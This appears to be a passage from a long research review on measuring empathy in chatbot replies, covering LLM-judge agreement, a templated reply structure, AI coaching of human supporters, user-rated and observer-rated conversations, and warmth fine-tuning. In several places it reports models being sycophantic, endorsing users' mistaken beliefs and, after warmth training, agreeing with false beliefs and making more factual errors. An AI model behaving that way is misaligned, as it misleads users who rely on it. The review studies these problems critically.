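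Huang and colleagues take this agreement between models as evidence that the rubric measures more than the judge's own stylistic preferences. The agreement does make it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of Claude Sonnet alone. But a preference shared by all the models would also produce high agreement, and such a preference is plausible because developers train their models on overlapping text and often tune them towards replies that people rate highly.

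Models' empathy scores can correlate much more strongly with each other than with how well understood the user feels. Suppose 15% of the variation in each model's scores reflects how well understood the user feels, 60% reflects a shared bias toward polished, validating prose, and 25% is noise specific to that model. If these parts are independent, any two models' scores correlate at 0.75, but each model's scores correlate with how well understood the user feels at only √0.15, or about 0.39. Averaging more models removes the noise but not the shared bias, so even a very large panel could raise that correlation to only √(0.15/0.75), or about 0.45.

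The same paper contains evidence of such a gap. Huang and colleagues also applied their rubric to ESConv, a public collection of emotional support chats between people. On 74 of these chats, Claude Sonnet's average scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three judge models from other companies. On the 65 chats with ratings from the people who had sought help, the rubric scores correlated at 0.17 with their ratings of the supporter's empathy and at 0.06 with the fall in their distress.

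With 65 chats, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.08 to 0.40. Most recipients gave a 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for any judge to predict. So 0.17 may understate how good the rubric is, but strong agreement among the models didn't guarantee strong agreement with the people receiving support. Huang and colleagues call the model-only check one piece of evidence among several and plan a study with human raters.

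In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a model scored conversations on the six Lend an Ear components, and independent human raters then read pairs of conversations and chose the more empathic one. The raters reliably recognised replies that followed the rubric's principles as more expressive of empathy. Because they had to choose between two conversations, a tendency to rate generously could not inflate the result. However, the raters had not taken part in the conversations, and one conversation in a pair may also have been longer or better written. Researchers can reduce the second problem by testing judges on replies that differ only in empathy.

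## The shared template in model replies and the coaching of human writers

Replies with the same rubric scores can have very different structures, so average ratings can't reveal whether replies share a pattern, however many people rate them. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, recorded what each phrase of a reply does for the reader and the order of the phrases. Most of the model replies followed one loose pattern.

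### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues call these moves tactics. Three raters worked through replies to people seeking support on Reddit and revised their categories until ten remained.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
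| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Reappraisal | R | "that was out of your control" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Self-disclosure | – | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | – | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Questioning | – | "How are you feeling?" |

The first study used 101 posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 each answered every post, producing another 303 replies. The three raters agreed well on a sample of 100 replies (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them then coded the rest.

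People and models both averaged between five and six different tactics per reply, but the models used the same ones repeatedly. Paraphrasing, validation and advice each appeared in at least 89% of every model's replies. Personal experiences appeared in 17% of the human replies and in none of the models' replies.

### The template

Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote each reply as a string of letters, counting consecutive uses of one tactic as a single use. They then looked for a pattern that fitted many replies and covered most of each one. The longest version is:

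`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A question mark means the item is optional. A plus sign means one or more tactics from the set in brackets, in any order. The reply may start with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases and validates, and may add another emotional expression or some encouragement. After this opening, a practical block of advice, information and paraphrasing alternates with a supportive block of validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal. A short reply also fits the pattern if it ends after any complete block, and a long one may continue beyond it.

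A second study tested the template on replies to 1,000 new posts, using replies from newer models and the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the replies this time. In the table, "opening" means everything up to and including the first practical block. For replies that fit the full template, the last column gives the average share of tactics, not words, that the template covers.

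| Writer | Fits the opening | Fits the full template | Share of tactics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| Freelancers | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

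The template is fairly loose after the opening, because the seven tactics in its practical and supportive blocks can come in any order. A reply with the right opening fails to fit only if it shares a personal experience, asks a question or offers help before the pattern is complete. About a third of the freelancers' replies with the right opening failed this way, compared with 1% to 8% of the models'. The template therefore amounts to a standard opening and the absence of three tactics that models rarely use. One of these, sharing a personal experience, would be dishonest coming from a model.

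The 6% figure for Reddit commenters may also understate how often people follow the template when they are trying to comfort someone. Nobody had asked the commenters to be empathetic, and 68% of them talked about their own experiences. The freelancers were told to give their best empathic response, and 40% of their replies fit the template. The freelancers' figure is the fairer comparison with the models, though Gueorguieva and colleagues can't rule out that a few freelancers used AI, which would make the 40% too high.

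### An invented reply

Suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the second time and dread telling their parents, who paid for the lessons. The invented reply below illustrates the template.

| Words | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry that | Emotional expression | Opening |
| you failed again after all that practice. | Paraphrasing | Opening |
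| It makes sense that | Validation | Opening |
| you're dreading the talk with your parents. | Paraphrasing | Opening |
| You could tell them tonight, before they ask. | Advice | Practical block |
| The examiner's report lists the mistakes that cost you marks. | Information | Practical block |
| This will matter much less in a year, | Reappraisal | Supportive block |
| and you've kept going when it was hard. | Empowerment | Supportive block |
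| Try booking a lesson on those mistakes alone. | Advice | Practical block |

All nine tactics fit the template, so it covers 100% of the reply. A friend might have written, "Ugh, I failed mine twice. What went wrong?" That reply consists of an emotional expression, a self-disclosure and a question. It stops fitting the template at the second step, but the learner might still prefer it.

### How the replies were rated

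Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people on Prolific rate the 593 replies from the first study for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw four to eight replies, along with the original posts, and did not know who had written the replies. At least one was by a freelancer and at least one by a model. The freelancers' replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.14 for Llama, 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.20 for Qwen. The standardised mean differences between the models and the freelancers were between 0.37 and 0.45, so a random model reply would score higher than a random human one about 61% of the time.

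The AskDocs comparison left open whether the model's replies were rated higher because they were longer. In this study, the prompt asked the models for 100 to 150 words, while the freelancers had no limit. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers, but Llama averaged 147 and Qwen 166. Llama and Qwen still got higher ratings than the freelancers, so length can't explain their lead.

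Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models do well because they have learned a template people like. This is plausible, but they don't report whether replies that fit the template scored higher than replies that didn't. The freelancers' replies could be used for a first check, since about 117 fit the template and 173 did not.

### What ratings of single replies leave out

A rater who reads a handful of replies to different posts has almost no chance of noticing that hundreds of others share their structure. Even carefully comparing one model reply with one human reply wouldn't help, because both contain about the same number of different tactics. Average ratings don't reveal the shared structure either, since a hundred replies with identical structures get the same average score as a hundred with varied structures if they are equally appealing one at a time.

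The two sets could be very different for someone who confides in a chatbot every evening. "It makes sense that you feel this way" may be a comfort the first time but sound like a recorded message by the fortieth. New readers could therefore all rate a formula highly while its regular users tire of it.

However, the template results compare each model with a group of people. Three models wrote the 303 model replies in the first study, while 27 people wrote the 290 human ones. Someone who always turns to the same friend also gets used to that friend's habits, and the friend may have a template too. Each freelancer answered at least ten posts, so the data could be used to measure how repetitive individuals are, but Gueorguieva and colleagues report only the combined figures. The results are stronger evidence for their other worry, that millions of people receiving similar replies might come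 to write and expect empathy in the same way.

### Whether the formula wears thin

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable after several interactions, but they did not test this. A direct test would give some people templated replies for several weeks, give others equally good replies with varied structures, and compare how each group's ratings changed. None of the three studies below did that, though each is relevant.

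Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, looked for repetition within conversations. Models repeated a tactic from one turn in the following turn 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. Users were less willing to return after conversations with more repetition, but the correlation was weak (−0.29) and, judging by its p-value, came from only about 70 conversations. Some other problem in the conversation could have caused both the repetition and the reluctance. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long out of date.

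*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking, and had them chat with their version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 1.7 points a week across all versions. Llama 3.1 is one of the models whose replies fit the template, so the decline is what we would expect if people tire of the template. But fading novelty or a shortage of things to talk about would produce the same decline, and no group received replies with a more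 varied structure for comparison.

People may keep using a chatbot even after they tire of its replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people spent three weeks using a chatbot that readily agreed with them. By the end, they were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. When offered a choice of styles, most people preferred the agreeable one because it made them feel most understood.

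### The case for the template

Counsellors and doctors learn to validate and paraphrase because people tend to respond well to both. Validating someone means telling them that their reaction is reasonable, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite experiments in which this improved the mood of people in pain. Paraphrasing shows the speaker that the listener took in what they said, and lets the speaker correct a misunderstanding. A nurse who uses the same two steps with every frightened patient isn't doing anything wrong, and each patient encounters them only a few times. The template also doesn't dictate the content, so a model can use the same structure to accurately paraphrase what one person says about a divorce and what another says about exam results.

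The template also differs from the training of human helpers, which encourages open questions and warns against unsolicited advice. Open questions were rare in the models' single replies, and at least 89% of each model's replies in the first study contained advice. However, 89% of the freelancers' replies did too, and some of the posts may have asked for advice.

Newer models may give less unsolicited advice. When Kumar and colleagues had four models play the supporter in short conversations, GPT-4o's median score for unsolicited advice was 3 out of 5. The median for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was 1, the lowest possible, and all three scored the maximum for encouraging the other person to say more.

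### Coaching people to express empathy

Those simulated conversations were a side test in an experiment on whether a model can teach people the same skills. Kumar and colleagues recruited 968 Americans, each of whom had three four-minute chats on the Lend an Ear platform. In each chat, GPT-4o played someone with a problem, such as a job loss or a parent's cancer diagnosis, and the participant tried to support them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, which differed in what happened between chats.

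| Group | Between chats | Gain in overall score | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | – | 2.9% |
| Video | Two clips of under a minute by a communication expert | 0.55 SD | 9.0% |
| AI coach | Personal feedback from GPT-4o, with follow-up questions allowed | 0.98 SD | 21.6% |
| Combined | Both | 1.26 SD | 26.3% |

The overall score, which can range from −12 to 12, adds the three helpful Lend an Ear components, such as validating emotions, and subtracts the three unhelpful ones, such as unsolicited advice. A person "reliably improved" if their gain was too large to attribute to measurement noise. Even with the coach, most individuals' gains were small enough that they could have been noise.

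Kumar and colleagues equate one standard deviation (SD) with 2.9 points, but scores in the first chat had an SD of 4.1. With that figure, the coach's effect would be about 0.7 SD, which is still large for feedback averaging 122 words. The coach improved all six components compared with the control group, from 0.59 SD for encouraging elaboration to 0.22 SD for talking about oneself. The videos reduced unsolicited advice by 0.56 SD, about as much as the coach did (0.57 SD).

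The main weakness is that GPT-4o played the distressed person, coached the participants and scored the results, using the same principles for coaching and scoring. Participants may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o scores highly, though human raters also preferred the higher-scoring conversations, which is some reassurance. Kumar and colleagues say that with a gain as large as the coach's, an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. But their fitted model gives about 58% for a gap of 2.9 points, so the improvement would often be hard to see. The experiment took about 20 minutes and had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether participants were better at comforting people afterward.

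Coaching did not make people write like chatbots. The template's opening appeared in 13.0% of the coached group's first conversations and 12.6% of its third conversations. Only 1.3% of the group's later conversations contained a complete phrase the coach had recommended.

Kumar and colleagues also measured the difference in meaning between each message and the most similar message by another participant in the same group and situation. A score of 0 means identical, and the median stayed between 0.40 and 0.44. By the third chat, the combined group was 0.024 below the control group and the video group was 0.015 below, both statistically significant differences. The coached group was 0.011 below, which was not statistically significant. People taught the same principles may have come to write slightly more alike, but their messages still varied much more than those of the simulated model supporters,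 whose averages were between 0.18 and 0.20. Each of those averages comes from one model answering the same five situations repeatedly, while the human figures come from hundreds of people.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Before the chats, participants filled in two questionnaires about how empathetic they were. Their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. Their judgements of their own chats were hardly a better guide to those scores. After 87% of the chats, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o gave that rating to only 9%. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. Kumar and colleagues use the term "silent empathy effect" for people feeling empathy but failing to put it into words.

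The questionnaires are weak evidence for this because they measure concern poorly. One asks whether people feel pain in their own leg when a film character's leg is injured, and someone who says no may still be a devoted friend. The other has a single item, "I am an empathetic person." Participants were also comforting a character played by a model, and some may have felt very little for it.

The coaching results are more convincing. A few sentences of feedback are unlikely to have made anyone much more caring, yet scores rose within minutes. Participants wrote about as many words after coaching as before, so they don't seem to have simply put in more effort. Many apparently already had some goodwill but did not know which words would convey it. In their first chat, about a mother's cancer diagnosis, one coached participant talked about their own mother's illness and told the partner to take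 a leave of absence. In their third, about a father's death, they asked "what is your fondest memory of him?"

A low human score in a comparison with a model may therefore reflect weak expression rather than weak concern. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to improve its doctors' messages, because a short course could fix poor wording but probably not indifference. It matters less to patients, who can't be comforted by concern that the messages don't express.

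Coaching also affects how to interpret a model's lead over human writers. Developers tune models to produce highly rated replies, while most of the human writers in these comparisons had no recent practice or feedback. Adding a group of coached writers would show how much of the lead a few minutes of training can remove.

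## Ratings of whole conversations, by users and by observers

Most people who confide in a chatbot exchange several messages with it. Advice that suits the first message may be wrong later, after the person has already rejected it, and only a rater who knows the rest of the conversation can notice. For the SENSE-7 dataset, Suh and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot's replies in their own conversations. In *HEART* (2026), a team from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three universities instead asked outside observers to compare human and model replies to the same unfinished conversation.

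### Users rating their own chatbot

Suh and colleagues recruited employees of a large technology company. Over about four weeks, each participant had at least five conversations with an assigned chatbot, whenever they wanted help with something. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, GPT-4 prompted to be empathetic, Llama 2, or GPT-3.5 with an extra step that noted the user's aims and details worth remembering. Participants didn't know which version they had. The 109 people who finished the study produced 695 conversations, of which 44% were information tasks, 30% personal issues and 26% problems at work.

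After each conversation, participants labelled every reply from very poor (1) to very good (5), both for empathy overall and on seven dimensions. They could mark a dimension as not applicable. They then rated the whole conversation on the same dimensions. Participants already knew how the conversation had ended when they labelled the first reply, so the labels don't record reactions as they happened.

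| Dimension | What the replies should show | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognition of the user's feelings | Good: naming the pressure on someone struggling to support a family |
| Cognitive understanding | A grasp of the user's perspective and goals | Poor: general tips for someone who wanted a detailed training plan |
| Response appropriateness | Adaptation to the user, including when to give advice | Poor: pushing one solution at someone who kept describing their feelings about their boss |
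| Prosocial expression | Concern and a wish to help | Good: telling someone they were doing well and should keep going |
| Interest | Curiosity about the user's experiences | Poor: listing five solutions to a conflict with a friend without exploring it |
| Contextual understanding | Attention to the user's particular circumstances | Poor: generic suggestions for someone describing possible depression |
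| Relational continuity | Memory of earlier details | Good: recalling that someone had been cutting their dog's walks short |

Users barely distinguished between the seven dimensions in their ratings. Among the 2,324 turns they rated on all seven, internal consistency was 0.96, and only 8.4% were rated poor on one dimension and good on another. Users seem to have formed one general impression of each reply, much as the experts did with the Perceived Empathy questions.

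### Differences between people and topics

Suh and colleagues conclude that judgements of empathy are highly individual and depend on context. Their statistics support the first claim better than the second.

Suh and colleagues modelled the overall rating of each conversation using the chatbot, the topic, the participant's characteristics and whether any reply had been poor. These predictors explained 29% of the variation. Stable differences between participants that the predictors did not capture explained about another 20%. Judging from the published variance, those differences had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so ratings depended about as much on the participant as on the chatbot. GPT-4 with the empathetic prompt scored 0.35 to 0.47 points above the other three chatbots. However, the researchers based that prompt on the same seven dimensions that participants rated, which would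 tend to raise its scores.

Before each conversation, participants said how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). Compared with an information task, they wanted about 0.7 points more for a personal issue and 0.4 points more for a problem at work. But neither the topic nor the desired level significantly predicted how empathetic they later found the chatbot. Reply length didn't either, although replies averaged 1,827 characters from Llama 2 and 651 from GPT-3.5. Participants who trusted AI more gave higher ratings, but the statistical model had 30 coefficients, so one or two could be significant by chance.

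Outside raters also differ a great deal. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an experiment with written advice in which differences between raters accounted for 31% of the variance in ratings of emotional empathy, and differences between texts for 11%. For cognitive empathy, the figures were 18% and 11%. If a single rating of emotional empathy has a reliability of 0.11, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that each text would need about 33 raters to reach 0.8. Individual taste therefore affects outside ratings too. But researchers can average many outside raters' opinions of the same text, while a private conversation has only one user to rate it.

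### What made users' ratings fall

Conversations with at least one reply that the user marked poor on any dimension scored 0.66 points lower overall than the rest, after adjustment for the other predictors. Suh and colleagues take this as evidence that a single bad reply can spoil a conversation, which is plausible but not very clear from the ratings.

The published averages imply that about a quarter of the conversations, roughly 170, contained a poor reply. At least 295 replies were poor, so these conversations averaged nearly two poor replies each. Participants considered empathy relevant to only about 4.6 turns per conversation, so rating one of those replies 2 instead of 4 would lower the average for those turns by about 0.43 points. Averaging could therefore explain much of the drop. The same person also gave both ratings within minutes, so an annoyed user may have marked down everything.

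The comments are better evidence of what went wrong. One participant, worried about several projects, received seven suggestions and said that was overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more suggestions. The participant called this empathy superficial and said they would have felt invalidated if a person had replied that way. Another participant described feeling guilty about suing a sister. The chatbot said it couldn't provide the help they needed and recommended a professional. The participant accepted the recommendation but objected to the chatbot starting with it.

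An outsider would hardly notice other failures. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt" and received advice on adopting a child, but had meant adopting a leadership style. Someone reading the transcript would probably consider the reply reasonable until the user explained. The same participant marked replies down for not including videos, which they had never requested. Another participant saw understanding in a disclaimer that some examples were simplified, taking it as a sign that the chatbot had considered the request from several perspectives.

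### Predicting what users felt

Suh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could predict the users' ratings from the transcripts. They gave it the definitions of the seven dimensions and 672 complete conversations, and compared its score for each with the average of the user's labels.

GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the users' averages, so its ranking of the conversations agreed weakly with theirs. It chose the user's level 49% of the time. Always answering "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, because users gave 314 of the 672 conversations that rating. Suh and colleagues also report that 96% of GPT-4o's answers were within one level of the user's. Always answering "good" would have achieved 97%, because users rated another 290 conversations good and 48 neutral.

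Some of the poor performance may come from differences between users that don't appear in any transcript. The study had no human observers, so we can't tell whether a person reading the same conversations would have predicted the ratings better.

### Observers choosing the next reply

*HEART* started from ESConv, the collection of support chats between people that Huang and colleagues also used. It cut off 280 conversations at an emotional moment, just before the supporter replied. For another 20, it used a language model to rewrite the help seeker's messages to be hostile.

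Three people, from a pool of 12 crowd workers and clinicians, wrote the next message for each conversation, as did 16 models. All had instructions to write one to three sentences, which limits the models' usual advantage in length. Raters then compared two replies at a time, without knowing who had written them.

The rubric has five dimensions:

- Human alignment: does the reply sound like something a thoughtful person might say?
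- Empathic responsiveness: does it acknowledge and validate the person's feelings?
- Attunement: does it respond to the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation?
- Resonance: does it move the conversation forward, for example with a relevant question or a concrete next step?
- Task-following: does it address the person's goals without overstepping, such as by giving medical advice?

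Raters read a conversation of several turns but judged only one reply, and nobody continued the conversation after it. The design can test whether a reply fits what came before, but not whether a supporter could keep helping for another ten messages.

Human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with 17.4% ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's reply 57% of the time. This modest lead is an average over all 16 models, which differed widely.

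The researchers also gave each writer an Elo score, a system borrowed from chess. The difference between two scores gives the expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The table applies this formula to a selection of the scores.

| Writer | Elo score | Expected wins against "Best Human" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,612 | 64% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1,604 | 63% |
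| GPT-o3 | 1,588 | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,541 | 54% |
| "Best Human" | 1,510 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1,496 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,471 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,385 | 33% |
| Original ESConv supporters | 1,343 | 28% |

Eight of the 16 models scored above "Best Human". The original supporters came last, so a study that used the dataset's own replies as its human standard would have found that every model scored above it.

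The scores correlated at 0.70 with an index of general ability in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. But GPT-4.1 mini scored well above Gemini 2.5 Pro despite being much lower on that index.

The article describes its methods inconsistently, which is a reason not to take the ranking too literally. It says its human standard is the top-scoring of three human replies to each conversation, but calls this "Average Human" in one place and "Best Human" in another. If it is the best of three, a typical person did worse than the table suggests. The article also contradicts itself on whether there were 15 human raters or eight, whether they saw the rubric and whether they could declare a tie.

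The published win rates don't match the Elo scores either. By the Elo formula, GPT-5 should beat an average opponent about 66% of the time, but its win rate on the leaderboard is 85.9%. LLM judges supplied the win rates, and the article is unclear about whose choices produced the Elo scores. Hippocratic AI also makes Polaris 4.0, which came second and whose speed the article praises at length. Independent researchers should repeat the ranking before anyone relies on it.

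### Agreement between people and LLM judges

The researchers compared human and LLM judgements on 1,125 pairs of replies. People agreed with the LLM judges 78.7% of the time and with one another 79.5% of the time. Two raters choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so 78.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57 if there were no ties.

Agreement between people and models fell to 61.3% on pairs where the human raters had no clear consensus and the LLM judges were also divided. When people and models disagreed, the LLM judges were more likely to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." This is a serious weakness in judging whole conversations, because the main reason to show judges the earlier turns is so they can notice whether a reply uses them. The LLM judges also agreed with one another more often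 (85.9%) than with people, as Chi and colleagues' two models did.

### When the person resists help

According to the abstract of *HEART*, people remained better than models at reframing a problem, naming tension and changing tone, particularly when the person seeking help was hostile. In the 20 hostile conversations, human writers more often acknowledged the frustration or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations.

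If someone types "You're not even listening", a supporter might reply "I seem to have missed something" and ask what it was. Repeating that the person's feelings make sense may only confirm the complaint. The participant in SENSE-7 who received a second list of suggestions had a similar experience.

The ratings are weaker evidence for a human advantage. The article reports that the leading models beat the "Average Human" on ordinary conversations but only tied with it on hostile ones. It gives no win rate for the tie, and it says that overall Elo scores were similar for both kinds of conversation. With only twenty conversations, a tie is hard to distinguish from a clear lead for the models. If each conversation counted as a single comparison, a 57% win rate would have a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 79%.

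The hostile messages also came from a language model, and real resistance may look different. For example, someone who doubts that talking will help may write shorter and shorter answers without becoming angry. The result justifies studying resistance with more conversations and real users, but it doesn't yet establish that people handle resistance better.

### What users know and observers can compare

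Users know what they meant, what they had hoped for and whether a reply helped, so the SENSE-7 participants could notice failures that weren't visible in the transcript. But they knew they were talking to a program, which lowers ratings in experiments that label each reply's author. They also saw no human reply to the same message, so a rating of 4 might mean that the chatbot was as good as a kind colleague or only that it was good for a chatbot.

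Users may well have such a separate standard in mind. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation of human empathy. Most thought the chatbot didn't really care, even when it recognised their emotions correctly. Participants also said that users could know this and still find the replies comforting. A user could therefore give a high rating while believing that the chatbot didn't care.

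The people who finished SENSE-7 were also a favourable group, since they worked in technology and mostly liked AI. The analysis excludes 42 of the 151 people who submitted a conversation because they didn't complete the study. Some of them may have left because the chatbot wasn't useful to them.

Observers in a study such as *HEART* can compare a human and a model reply to the same message without knowing which is which, which the SENSE-7 users can't do. But observers have no personal stake in the conversation. They don't have to decide whether to leave a partner, and they won't mind if a reply suggests something the person has already tried. Choosing raters with similar experiences only partly helps. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) used other members of the same support platform as raters, but they were still reading messages written to someone else. The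 comparisons of chatbots with health professionals have the same limitation, since none of their raters was the patient who had asked the question.

Neither SENSE-7 nor *HEART* has ratings of the same replies from both recipients and observers. The best evidence on whether recipients and observers agree comes from replies written by people. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, recipients' ratings agreed weakly with the crowd's and hardly at all with the experts'. In SENSE-7, where chatbots wrote the replies, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with users' ratings. This is higher than the 0.17 that Huang and colleagues found for ESConv, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

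In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) compared a model judge's ratings with those of readers who imagined being the recipient. Four language models, laypeople and licensed mental health professionals wrote replies to people facing online abuse. GPT-4o scored all the replies for perspective-taking, emotional validation and action orientation (encouragement to act). Then 431 people imagined receiving the abuse and rated a sample of the replies on the same qualities.

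| Quality | Models' lead over professionals, GPT-4o as judge (SMD) | GPT-4o's lead over professionals, human readers (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Emotional validation | 4.67 | 0.80 |
| Action orientation | 4.67 | 1.01 |

The judge and the readers agreed that the model replies were better, but the models' leads were four to eight times as large in the judge's scores. This is partly because GPT-4o gave the models' replies almost identical scores, which shrinks the standard deviation and inflates the SMD, while the readers' scores varied with personal taste. GPT-4o was also judging some of its own replies. The size of a lead in a model judge's scores is therefore a poor guide to its size among the people a reply is meant for.

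Even the user's own rating can miss a problem with a reply, because a person may feel well understood by a reply that endorses their mistaken belief about a friend. Chi and colleagues recommend measuring such behaviour separately from how supported the user feels. An observer who doesn't share the belief may be more likely to notice that the reply endorsed a mistake.

### Whether higher ratings lead to better outcomes

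Human therapists' empathy is moderately correlated with better results for their clients. No study seems to have followed chatbot users after an empathy rating to track later help-seeking or treatment. The available studies cover shorter periods and use less direct measures.

In SENSE-7, users' overall empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with feeling that they had completed their task and at 0.60 with wanting to use the chatbot again for that task. Users gave all three opinions in the same sitting, so a halo effect could account for much of the correlation. Suh and colleagues also recorded each person's mood before and after every conversation. They don't report in the article whether mood improved more after highly rated conversations, but the data should allow someone to check.

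Bergner and colleagues measured how well readers thought they could cope with the abuse, but the readers were only imagining it and answered right after reading a reply. Their answers can't show whether anyone would later report a harasser or sleep better. Huang and colleagues did measure a real change, the fall in distress over an ESConv chat, but it was almost unrelated to the model's scores.

The longest test is in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise more. One was told not to be empathetic, one responded as GPT-4o normally does, and one looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded to them as health professionals tend to. Over six weeks, thirteen people used all three versions for two weeks each.

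| Measure (average) | Not empathetic | Ordinary | Most empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rating of "empathetic" | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Daily steps, reported by users | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |

None of these differences was significant, and users could hardly tell the versions apart. But intention and confidence rose faster over time with the most empathetic version than with the one told not to be empathetic, by 0.011 points a day on each measure. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy may affect people who don't consciously notice it. If so, empathy could change a user's behaviour without changing the empathy rating they give.

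But 0.011 points a day adds up to less than a tenth of a point over a week, and the *p*-values of 0.031 and 0.047 come from an analysis with many comparisons. The study began with 33 people, and 16 dropped out before trying all three versions. With 13 people left, the margin of error on each step count was around 700 steps, so the study could have missed a useful benefit or a harm of several hundred steps a day.

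## Training a model for warmth and testing whether that is empathy

Developers can use empathy ratings to train models as well as to compare them. They might train a model to imitate replies that people find warm, or reward it for replies that an automatic judge scores highly. Either way, the model may get worse at things the rating doesn't cover, such as factual accuracy.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that warmer models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that the training data had caused much of the decline, and that the score used in the first study measured warmth, not empathy. The reply adds a control that was missing from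 the first study, but some of its results still suggest that warmth makes models less reliable.

### How Ibrahim and colleagues trained the warm models

The researchers, at the Oxford Internet Institute, took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a tool called ShareGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound like the user's closest friend, with instructions to keep every fact. They told it to show empathy specific to the user's situation, but also to offer reassurance and use informal language and an inclusive "we". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of empathy from the effect of acting like a friend.

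They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they used an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, to estimate how likely a reply would be after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". In its simplest form:

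warmth = ln(probability of the reply after a warm opening / probability after a cold opening)

The warm openings mention a friend, lover, mentor or idol, and the cold ones a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. A reply twice as likely after the warm openings as after the cold ones would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The calculation doesn't use the user's message, so a reply can score well without showing any understanding of it.

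The researchers trained the models on the rewritten replies, not on this score. They tested each model after two passes through the data, when its warmth had mostly stopped rising.

### More errors, especially after sad messages

The models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 questions that invited disinformation. They answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

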